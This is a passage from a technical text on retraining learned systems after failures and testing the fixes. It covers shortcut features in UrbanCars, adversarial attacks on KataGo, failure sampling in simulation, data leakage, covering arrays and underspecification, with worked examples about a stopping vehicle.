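| The incident, with and without the van | 12 | 13.5 | 98% | 96% |
| The same, plus rain by day and a dry night, both at 15 m/s | 12 | 15 | 90% | 6% |

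One extra recording that differs only in the van removes the dependence on the van. The vehicle now also stops on the wet descent by day and the dry descent at night, although no example included a slope. It stops there only because it slows down whenever the road is wet or dark.

In the last row, the engineer tries to stop that unnecessary slowing. The model can't fit all four examples by adding up separate effects, so the engineer adds another weight that applies only when it is both rainy and dark. Training then reproduces the 12 m/s patch exactly, and the model loses its accidental coverage of the descents. The training loss is zero in all three rows, so the engineer could not have detected any of these problems from it.

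### Correcting one shortcut and strengthening another

The parked van is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the correct output in the training data but not elsewhere. Real recordings contain many possible shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a set of images for studying two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The network must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

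In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%. Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy at these frequencies. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background did not match, 11.2 points lower when only the object did not, and 69.2 points lower when neither did. As with rain and darkness in the stopping example, the two conditions together do far more harm than either does alone.

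Li and colleagues then tried four methods that reweight or resample the training data using labels for the shortcuts. When given labels for only one shortcut, all four methods reduced the network's reliance on that shortcut and increased its reliance on the other, regardless of which one was labeled. The effect was largest for SUBG, which balances the combinations in the training set.

| Training | Accuracy at training frequencies | Change when the background misleads | Change when the object misleads | Change when both mislead |
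|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG with background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG with object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG with both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The second row would look like a complete success if only the labelled shortcut were tested. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often each of the four combinations occurs. At the training frequencies, the error rate rises from 2.4% to 7.4%. If all four were equally common, the error rate would average about 25% both before and after the fix.

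Methods that infer the labels have the same problem. EIIL, for example, uses a partly trained network to guess which images contain a shortcut. After one pass through the data, that network depends mainly on the background, so EIIL cuts the background gap to 4.2 points while the object gap grows to 24.7. After a second pass, the network has begun to depend more on the object, and EIIL leaves a background gap of 21.5 points and an object gap of 6.8. An engineer could reverse which failure the retraining fixes by changing the number of passes, a setting that looks unimportant.

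Li and colleagues' own method did narrow every gap, to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, along with a classifier that sets each layer's weight. But it requires the engineer to know the types of shortcut in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that the usual tests confirm only that a network avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead the network to exploit unknown ones.

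### Why one group gets worse while the worst case improves

*MiMu* (2025) proposes another method for handling several shortcuts at once, but still lists the effect of how the shortcuts interact as unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the correct answer's score when it points to the correct answer, and subtracts the same amount when it points to a wrong one. The model is right if the total is positive.

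Suppose the car itself contributes 3, the background 2 and the object 4. An engineer can reduce a shortcut's contribution to zero by training on copies of the images in which the shortcut varies at random.

| Misleading features | Score before | Background neutralised | Object neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Object only | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Background only | 5 | 7 | 1 |

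Neutralising the background raises the lowest score from −3 to −1, but it also turns a correct answer into a wrong one when only the object misleads, because the background had been compensating for the object. Neutralising the object instead corrects every case, because the car's 3 outweighs the background's 2. The engineer therefore doesn't have to find every shortcut, as long as the remaining ones are weaker in total than the real feature.

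The UrbanCars results fit this account. In all eight tests with labels for only one shortcut, accuracy rose when both shortcuts misled but fell when only the unlabelled one misled. Alavi also tested the prediction on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Neutralising the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark misled. Neutralising the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background misled. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, to 85.8% with the watermark neutralised, and to 98.2% with both neutralised.

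These losses are small, but they grow with the number of remaining shortcuts. Alavi neutralised four of eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four shortcuts pointed to the wrong animal.

The theory is exact only for the linear model, and one of its predictions failed on deep networks. Further changes should not have affected accuracy on images where the only misleading shortcuts had already been neutralised, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi is the sole author and discloses using AI tools for the theory, proofs and experiments, so the agreement with Li and colleagues' earlier measurements is useful support.

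Editing an example can change the correct answer without anyone changing the label. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other class under the old label. With only the background neutralised, 5% of such examples reduced worst-case accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The equivalent mistake for the stopping vehicle would be to edit a recording of a dry night so that the road looks wet, but keep the label of 15 m/s. The network would then learn the behaviour that caused the collision.

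### Retraining against new attacks in Go

A much longer series of attempts to retrain away one weakness comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but it misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. Researchers trained an opponent that exploited this weakness to beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The trick is simple enough that amateurs can learn both to use it and to defend against it.

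Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which began some of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a new attacker and retraining the program to beat it. The third used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network's structure caused the weakness. The team then trained new attackers against each defended program.

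| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games to one attacker and 65% to another |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 version | Not comparable | Lost 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent | Lost 81% to one attacker and 42% to another |
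| Different network type | Not comparable | Still lost to ring attacks |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from games with different amounts of lookahead. They do show that testing a defence against the old attack reveals little. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". The new attackers also needed little computing. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat.

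Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original, differing in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. A person could handle all of these variations in much the same way. The retrained program had learned to recognise particular rings but not the general danger. Because the third defence failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs practise only against copies of themselves.

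This is a harsher test than most autonomous systems face, because the attacker searches for the program's weaknesses. A failure region that an attacker can always find might almost never come up in ordinary traffic. Retraining also had some effect. The attacker that had won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program looked further ahead, at 4,096 positions per move. At the same setting, the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended program. For a robotaxi, the Go results are good evidence that related failures can survive many rounds of retraining, but they can't show how often passengers would encounter them.

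### Keeping earlier skills

Retraining can also make a network forget, because the same weights produce its outputs in every situation. A change that lowers the loss on new recordings therefore also alters its behaviour elsewhere. If the training data no longer includes the old examples, the loss doesn't penalise new errors on them. In the first row of the stopping example's training table, the vehicle has begun to slow down for any parked van by day, a situation it used to handle properly.

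The common remedy is to keep old examples in the training set. During the nine rounds, the Go program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general ability. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to the old games still being in its training data. They didn't test this explanation by repeating the training without those games. The attackers could still beat earlier versions of the program even though their own old games had dropped out of the data, which suggests that a system can sometimes keep a skill without the old examples.

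Giving rare failures too much weight in retraining can make ordinary performance worse. SUBG with both labels made UrbanCars accuracy almost independent of the shortcuts, but it reduced accuracy at the training frequencies from 97.6% to 71.1%. Cutting every combination down to the size of the rarest one would leave about 1% of the images, which may explain much of the loss. KataGo's developer gave the failures little weight at first, starting only 0.08% of practice games from attack positions. The right proportion of rare cases depends on how much ordinary performance the operator can give up. A driving system that became worse in everyday traffic to handle a rare event could easily cause more collisions than it prevented.

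### Sampling failures and repairs in turn

Dawson and Fan's method alternates between finding failures and repairing them, using random sampling for both steps. The design parameters, x, may be drones' flight paths, generator settings or the weights of a neural network. The parameters outside the designer's control, such as wind or failed transmission lines, are y. A simulator returns a cost J(x, y), which is higher when the system does worse.

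For a given design, the method draws conditions with probability

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) e^{J(x, y)}

where p(y) is the prior, the assumed probability of those conditions in service. For a given set of failures y₁ to yₙ, it draws designs with probability

p(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(x) e^{−(1/n) Σ J(x, yᵢ)}

where p(x) is low for designs that are impractical. The first expression favours conditions that are both likely and harmful. The second favours practical designs whose average cost over those conditions is low.

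Suppose one failure has cost 5 and prior probability 0.001, and another has cost 3 and prior probability 0.05. Their weights are 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.15 and 0.05 × e³ ≈ 1.0, so the method draws the milder, more common failure almost seven times as often. A search for the worst case would return only the more severe failure. Random sampling would draw the milder failure 50 times as often as the severe one, but most of its runs would produce no failure.

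Suppose there is also a third set of conditions, with prior probability 0.1 and cost 0, and that a repair eliminates the common failure but raises the third set's cost to 2.

| Conditions | Prior | Cost before | Share of draws before | Cost after | Share of draws after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common failure | 0.05 | 3 | 80% | 0 | 5% |
| Rare, severe failure | 0.001 | 5 | 12% | 5 | 16% |
| Harmless before the repair | 0.1 | 0 | 8% | 2 | 79% |

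A new round of sampling on the repaired design concentrates on the problem the repair created, and the next repair has to address it. Testing the repaired design on the old samples would mostly confirm that the common failure was gone.

The full procedure begins with five or ten candidate designs and as many sets of conditions, all drawn from their priors. In each of up to 100 rounds, it draws new designs that do well against the current failures, selects the best, and draws new failures for that design. It draws these samples using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which makes small random changes to a sample and tends to keep those that raise its weight. If the simulator can calculate how the cost responds to each parameter, the method uses those gradients to guide the changes. It can also reduce the influence of the cost in early rounds, so that the samples spread out before they concentrate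 on failures.

The balance between severity and likelihood depends on the units of cost. If the engineer doubles every cost in the example, the rare failure's weight becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22 and the common one's becomes 0.05 × e⁶ ≈ 20, so the rare failure comes up slightly more often. An engineer who uses this method has to decide how much more damage a failure must do to get the same attention as one that is, say, ten times as likely, and should record that decision.

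### How well the sampled repairs worked

In the test on 100,000 random sets of conditions, both standard methods wrongly indicated that the drone formation and the power grid were safe. Only Dawson and Fan's predictions matched the worst performance in the test.

The quality of the repairs varied by task. The method produced much better drone formations than either alternative. On the grid, its generator schedules cost more under the best conditions but had far fewer very bad outcomes. On a third task, in which robots search an area for hidden targets, it did no better than training on random conditions. Random training sometimes performed better on average, and Dawson and Fan suggest mixing predicted failures with randomly drawn cases during repair, the same precaution the Go researchers took against forgetting.

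The weighting can find failures like the two-line blackout described by MIT News. If each line is out 5% of the time, adding a second failed line makes the conditions about 19 times less likely. The sampler will still draw the pair as often as the single failed line if losing both raises the cost by about 2.9 (the natural log of 19), which a complete blackout could easily do.

Dawson and Fan also tried a repair on a real robot arm that had to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. The design parameters were about 1,200 weights of a neural network that chose the height and force of the push. The outside parameters included the bottle's mass, friction and centre of gravity. The original network knocked the bottle over, and the repaired one pushed it aside. Dawson told MIT News that "in reality, this system fails when we predict it will". They published one example of failure and one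 of success, with no count of trials, so the result shows that a repair made in simulation can work on a real arm but not how reliably.

The method also requires a prior for every outside parameter. If that prior treats two failures as independent when a storm tends to cause both, the method will sample the two together too rarely, and the repair will do too little to fix that combination. Like any search in simulation, the method also misses failures caused by anything the simulator leaves out, such as an uneven table that catches the bottle's edge.

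### Retraining that stays close to the old network

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extended the method to systems that act on camera images, including driving networks with about 64,000 weights. Their repair step amounts to minimising

(1/n) Σ [J(x, yᵢ) − J*]₊ + λ‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the original set of weights and J* is the cost above which a run counts as a failure. The bracket [·]₊ keeps roughly the positive part, so the network gains little from improving runs that already succeed. The last term penalises large changes to the weights, and λ sets how strongly. As with a small provable edit, this makes forgetting less likely but can't rule it out.

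The search for failures also changed, so that severity above the threshold J* now adds little to a failure's weight. With a threshold of 2, the sampler would draw the common failure in the earlier example about 36 times as often as the rare, severe one, rather than seven times. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to reduce how often the system fails, but it is less suitable if a few failures could be catastrophic.

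The main test used a one-tenth-scale model car that had to overtake two others using a camera. Dawson and colleagues retrained the car's network entirely in simulation, then compared the original and retrained networks on conditions drawn at random from the prior.

| Network | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs of the model car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Retrained | 0.6% | 5% |

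The simulated result is evidence that retraining can improve performance on cases it did not include, because the 1,000 test cases were new random draws. The engineers had already trained the original networks for these camera tasks on randomised conditions. Dawson and colleagues report that more training of that kind could not improve the networks, but retraining on predicted failures did. They obtained similar improvements in other camera-based tasks, including a drone flying between obstacles.

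The results from the model car are much weaker, with five failures before the repair and one after. If the repair had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time. Both versions also failed several times as often on the real track as in simulation, so the simulator was missing something important about the car or its surroundings. The test conditions came from the same prior as the search, so the tests could not reveal failures in conditions that the prior excluded.

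Part of the improvement seems to come from attempting fewer risky manoeuvres. In the simulated overtaking task, the retrained network drove less aggressively and avoided the risky manoeuvre. That may be the right decision, but it resembles an undocumented limit on operation. An operator would want to know how often the car now stays behind a slow vehicle it could have passed safely.

### Choosing what to retrain on

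Recordings from the field usually differ in many ways at once, so training has difficulty separating the cause of a failure from incidental details. Pairs that differ in only one respect are more informative, as the scene with and without the van showed. Alavi's method looks for such differences automatically. It compares images that the network gets wrong with ones it confidently gets right, proposes features that might explain the errors, and tests each feature by editing it and measuring how much the network's output changes.

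Worst-case accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 20.0% to 94.1% when the method could choose from a library of exact edits, but only to 72.0% when it had to generate its own. With generated edits, accuracy in a test on hair colour in celebrity photographs ended slightly below that of the original network. On the images where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background. An engineer who uses an image generator to turn dry roads into wet ones should therefore check a sample of the results by hand before training on them.

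The engineer also has to decide which failures matter. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) leave this choice to a person. Their program searches combinations of changes to an input, such as 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation in an image, and the person selects which failures to correct before retraining. Their example is an object detector that fails equally in rain and snow but will operate in a tropical city, where only the rain matters. They aim to move failures into unlikely conditions, and their map of one network shows its main failure in a different place after retraining. If the operator later moves the detector to a colder city, the snow failures that the engineers left uncorrected will matter.

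For the stopping vehicle, a reasonable training set would include wet nights with and without parked vehicles, ordinary drives by day and on dry nights, and descents in several kinds of weather. The engineer should keep some failing descents out of the set and test the retrained network on them. If it handles them, it has at least learned something beyond its examples. Until then, retraining is no reason for the operator to lift a temporary ban on driving on wet nights.

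## Testing the fix on combinations of conditions

A fix should pass a replay of the incident before anyone spends time on other tests. But passing proves little, because the engineer designed the fix for that case. For example, retraining the Go program KataGo stopped the original ring attack but not newly trained ones. To find gaps in a fix, engineers need to test conditions they didn't use to make it, in combinations that didn't occur in the incident.

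### Why a random split of recordings leaks

Engineers who retrain a network often set aside a random share of their recordings for testing. With video, this puts nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. If a camera records ten frames a second and an engineer moves a random 20% of the frames to the test set, both neighbours of a test frame will also be in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% or so of test frames have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later, so the network can get them right by memorizing the training frames.

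*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of driving datasets, defines *leakage* as training with information that the system would not normally have in service. Leakage usually inflates estimates of the system's performance. The review describes a check that compares images across the split between training and test data by perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. This check finds near-identical frames but would probably miss two recordings of the same junction on different days.

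Test scores can be much higher when the test and training data share locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines networks that map the road around a car from its sensors. Two standard datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, repeat locations across their training and test data. When the data was split again to keep the locations separate, average scores fell by more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2, on a scale of 0 to 100. One network appeared to have learned to recognise where it was and recall the map from training. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, conclusions about which design works best may also be misleading if they are based on the original splits. An engineer who tests on locations from the training data could therefore choose the worse of two fixes.

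Recordings of failures can be even more alike than recordings of ordinary driving. If engineers retrained a network on recordings from five of the seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area closures and tested it on recordings from the other two, the same cones might appear in both sets.

### Holding out whole conditions

Suppose the engineer has 100 recordings of the stopping vehicle's collisions in the flat, rainy city, of which 90 are from wet, flat roads at night and 10 are from descents. The previous section's training examples produced two controllers. The narrow one slows to 12 m/s only on wet nights. The broad one also slows to 12 m/s on wet nights, and it slows to 13.5 m/s in rain alone or darkness alone. Neither controller was trained on descents.

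| Controller | Average score on 20 recordings chosen at random | Score on the 10 descents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0% |
| Broad | 98% | 80% |

The random sample correctly shows how well the narrow controller does in that city, but it doesn't show that coverage falls to 6% in the hilly one. About one random sample in ten would contain no descents, and both controllers would score 100% on those samples.

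Instead of splitting individual recordings at random, the engineer can hold out everything that shares a property.

| What the engineer holds out | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Places, such as whole junctions or cities | A network that has memorised locations | Weather that none of the places has had |
| Conditions, such as all wet descents | A fix that handles rain and slopes separately but not together | Conditions missing from every recording |
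| Mechanisms, such as all collisions caused by missed detections | Other causes of the same symptom | New conditions that trigger the original mechanism |
| Dates, such as everything after 1 June | Wear, new road layouts and software changes | Anything seasonal that the later months lack |

A sound fix can still fail a test on a held-out mechanism. For example, a speed rule based on stopping distance is expected to fail when the detector mistakes an object for a shadow. The operator still needs to know about that failure, because otherwise someone may announce that the vehicle no longer hits stationary objects.

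*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes Lanus and colleagues' set-difference coverage, which can show how new a test is. It compares the combinations of values in two datasets, for example by calculating the share of the test set's combinations that never occur in the training set. Suppose the training set contains a wet night, a wet day and a dry night, all on flat roads. A test on a wet downhill road by day contains three pairs of values. The training set includes wet with day, but not wet with downhill or day with downhill, so two-thirds of the pairs are new. A test on another wet, flat road at night contains no new pairs.

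A held-out set also loses its value once the engineer uses it to improve the fix. Suppose ten candidate fixes each have a true success rate of 80%, and the engineer tests them all on the same 20 held-out scenes and keeps the best. If their failures are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one candidate passes 19 or more scenes. The engineer would then report a success rate of at least 95% for a fix whose true rate is 80%.

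The usual precaution is to keep two held-out sets. The engineer compares candidate versions on one, and a colleague keeps the other and tests the final version on it once. If that version fails, the engineer can study the failing scenes and train on them, but the next version needs a new final set.

### Covering every small combination

The tester also has to decide which combinations to include. *t-way coverage* is the share of all possible combinations of t parameter values that appear in at least one test. A *covering array* is a list of tests in which all of them appear. For n parameters with v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

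C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the n parameters. Ten parameters with four values each have 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair of parameters has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720.

| Size of combination | Number to cover | Number in each test | Fewest tests that could cover them all | Chance that 30 random tests include a given one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
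| Pairs | 720 | 45 | 16 | 86% |
| Triples | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 38% |
| Quadruples | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 11% |

Covering arrays are short because each test covers many combinations at once. Some repetition is unavoidable, so they rarely reach the minimum in the table. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that practical arrays need up to two or three times that many tests. Covering all quadruples would then take roughly 500 to 800 tests, or 9 to 13 hours at a minute each. With random testing, about 2,800 tests would still leave one quadruple untested on average.

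According to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of parameters and v is the number of values each can take. An eleventh parameter would therefore add only about 4% more tests, although it quadruples the number of full combinations. With 34 on/off switches, 33 tests cover every triple of settings, while covering every full combination takes 17 billion. Using eight values per parameter instead of four would have a much larger effect, multiplying the tests needed for quadruples by about 16.

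### A pairwise array built by hand

In the stopping vehicle example, rain, light and slope each have two values. Rain and light have four combinations, so the array needs at least four rows: dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night. Each weather and each light condition must also appear with both a flat road and a descent. If the dry day is flat, the dry night and the wet day must be descents, so that dry weather and daylight are each tested on both slopes. The wet night must then be flat, because neither rain nor darkness has been paired with a flat road. These rows match the four-test array that NIST gives for three switches.

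| Test | Original vehicle | Narrow controller | Broad controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day, flat | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Dry, night, downhill | Hits | Hits | Stops |
| Wet, day, downhill | Hits | Hits | Stops |
| Wet, night, flat | Hits | Stops | Stops |
| Not in the array: wet, night, downhill | Hits | Hits | Hits |

Four tests are enough to show that the narrow controller leaves failures in place. The broad controller passes all four but still hits the object on a wet descent at night, where 12 m/s is too fast. This is a three-way failure, because the controller stops in time when only two of those conditions are present. If the engineer had made the first row a descent, the array would have consisted of the other four combinations, including the one that fails. A pairwise array is guaranteed to cover only pairs, and which triples it covers depends on how the tester built it.

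The original vehicle failed under any two conditions, so retraining raised the interaction order (the number of conditions that must combine to cause a failure) from two to three. Any fix that removes the simpler failures but leaves a more complex one raises the order. An engineer who found a failure by testing pairs of conditions should therefore test the fix on combinations of at least three.

A failing test also doesn't show which combination caused the failure. NIST suggests listing the combinations that occur in failing tests but in no passing test. For the narrow controller, both failing tests include a descent and neither passing test does, so a descent alone is a candidate. The vehicle stops in one additional test, a dry descent by day, which shows that a descent alone isn't enough to cause the failure.

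The method also works when parameters have different numbers of values. A test of Waymo's school-bus fix might vary these six:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Make of bus | The seven that Austin lent |
| Car's approach | From behind, head-on, from the left or from the right |
| Light | Day, low sun or dark |
| Remote assistant's reply | None, correct or wrong |
| Other vehicles pass the bus | Yes or no |
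| Something hides the stop arm | Yes or no |

There are 1,008 full combinations. Covering all pairs takes at least 28 tests, because the values in the two longest lists can be paired in 28 ways, and covering all triples takes at least 84. A four-hour session with two cars, like the one in Austin, would allow about 17 minutes for each of 28 tests. NIST's free ACTS tool can cover larger combinations for selected parameters and pairs for the rest, so the tester could cover every triple of approach, reply and hidden arm without doing the same for every make of bus.

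NIST notes that a thousand inputs are of little help if nobody knows the correct output for each, so the tester must decide what counts as a pass before running anything. Here, the car should stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds in, even after a wrong reply. The requirement to stay stopped after a wrong reply is included to test more than Waymo's November update was meant to fix.

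### How many conditions software failures need

Choosing t requires some idea of how many conditions the remaining failures depend on. NIST compiled the available studies of conventional software and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | | |
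| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | | |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | |
| TCAS collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | |

The samples vary in quality. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports. For medical devices, Kuhn and colleagues say only 109 of 342 recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and three of those 109 needed more than two. Investigators may find simple failures easier to describe, so the other 233 recalls could include more complex ones. The browser and server reports may overstate the number of conditions, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary when a report left that unclear. Researchers planted the TCAS errors, so those errors are less useful as evidence of what occurs naturally.

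Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of two classes of bug in the planner, including failures to find a feasible plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. The researchers did not investigate whether testing triples would have found the rest.

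The studies also don't clearly show that failures in service need more conditions than those in development. The medical devices were already in use, yet their failures were simpler than those of the browser and server, which were both early releases. The network security products were in use too, and their failures were among the most complex. NIST suggests that testing and use may gradually remove the simple failures and leave the complex ones, which would fit the network security products better than the medical devices.

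### Whether the rule carries over to learned systems

The numbers may be low because programs rarely test many variables at once. NIST examined 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in the software of five airborne systems. About 74% depended on one variable, 94% on at most two and 99% on at most four, though the largest depended on 19.

This reason doesn't apply well to a neural network, which has no branch for rain or darkness and instead adds up many small contributions. Suppose ten conditions each reduce a stopping margin of 11 m by 2 m. Any five together leave a margin of 1 m, but any six cause a collision. A set of tests that covers every combination of four conditions might include no failing test, even though the effects only add up and don't interact. Recording the margin as well as the outcome would again make the collision predictable.

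Continuous inputs create another difficulty because a covering array needs a short list of values. The tester divides each range into bins and assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout each bin, which is why Kuhn and colleagues call such testing "pseudoexhaustive" for continuous variables. The original vehicle stops on a flat road by day at a friction coefficient of 0.40 but not at 0.35, and a "wet" bin would contain both values. One test in that bin could give either result, and adding more parameters to the array would not help. The tester needs narrower bins near the point where the system starts to fail, or several tests within the bin.

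Even a system with few inputs can have a very large number of combinations to test. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The paper divides relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, making 192,000 combinations. The team's existing simulations, which had not been designed to cover the whole space, had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 6,455 combinations, or 3.4%. Each covered combination had about 305 rows on average, so the number of rows was a poor guide to coverage.

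Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they judged unable to lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute can change its altitude by only 533 feet in the last ten seconds before closest approach. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 combinations, of which 2.6% were covered, and the rest were listed to be turned into new tests. Excluding impossible encounters is sensible, but excluding diverging ones is riskier if the purpose is to test the advice, because a wrong instruction could turn one aircraft back towards the other.

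They had also reduced the space from 55 million combinations by assuming that the other aircraft flew level and by ignoring the system's previous advice. This kept the demonstration small, but an error that depends on earlier advice would not show up in the coverage figure. Waymo's police-direction failure also depended on earlier events. An officer signalled the car to stop, traffic hid him, and then the junction cleared. A list of conditions at one moment does not record the order of those events. Three events have only six orders, so a tester can run them all. For longer lists, NIST offers a tool that builds covering arrays of event sequences. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, found that bugs with indirect triggers tend to involve more factors. They expect combinatorial tests to find such bugs only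 if the indirect factors are present during testing.

How often a combination of conditions occurs in training also affects how a network handles it. In conventional software, one test can expose a fault that always occurs under a given combination, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that one occurrence in the training data may not be enough to influence a learned model. They measured how unevenly combinations occurred in an open dataset and trained several classical machine-learning models on it. Greater unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always correct it. This pilot study used one dataset and no deep networks, so it gives more support for counting how often each combination occurs than for setting any particular target.

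A combination of conditions such as "wet, night, downhill" covers many different camera images, and a network may handle one and fail on another. A covering array ensures that each combination gets at least one test, but a camera system needs several different scenes for each combination.

Some evidence suggests that coverage is useful for learned systems despite these problems. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to select handwritten digits that made a harder test for a model, and training sets that made models more robust. However, small images of digits are much simpler than traffic, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) acknowledges that critics have questioned coverage measures for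 deep learning. Stefani and colleagues also call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since it shows that someone tested a region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### Networks that score the same and behave differently

The narrow and broad controllers both stop in every recording from wet, flat nights, so those recordings cannot distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that large networks can also perform equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently in new conditions, even when they are trained on the same data with the same method. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

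The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a stronger network trained on far more images.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation between copies | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation between copies |
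|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also gave little indication of how it would do on altered ones, so an engineer could not have found the more robust copies by choosing those that scored highest on ordinary images.

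The average drops in accuracy were much larger than the differences between copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while two copies one standard deviation either side of the mean differed by fewer than 5, so retraining with a new seed would not have solved the problem. Copies also differed much less on ObjectNet's real photographs than on most of the artificially altered images. Underspecification is therefore only part of the reason networks fail in new conditions, but an ordinary test set cannot reveal it.

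D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease, again trained with different seeds. The training images came from four types of camera. The models' performance varied more on images from a fifth, unseen type than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of those images does not fully explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera. So if an operator fits a new camera to its vehicles, tests with the old one may not show which version of a network will work with the new one.

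A driving network's test result applies only to the set of weights tested. If an engineer retrains the network on the same data with a new seed, the new network needs the full test on held-out conditions, even if its ordinary score hasn't changed.

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of *stress test* to reveal such differences. The first compares performance across groups within the test set, such as wet and dry roads. The second changes the conditions of the whole set, for example by testing in a new city. The third changes one detail of a scene and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, as with the parked van in the training example. A covering array can supply the scenes for all three, but someone must still decide which outputs should stay the same.

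### Likely and unlikely combinations

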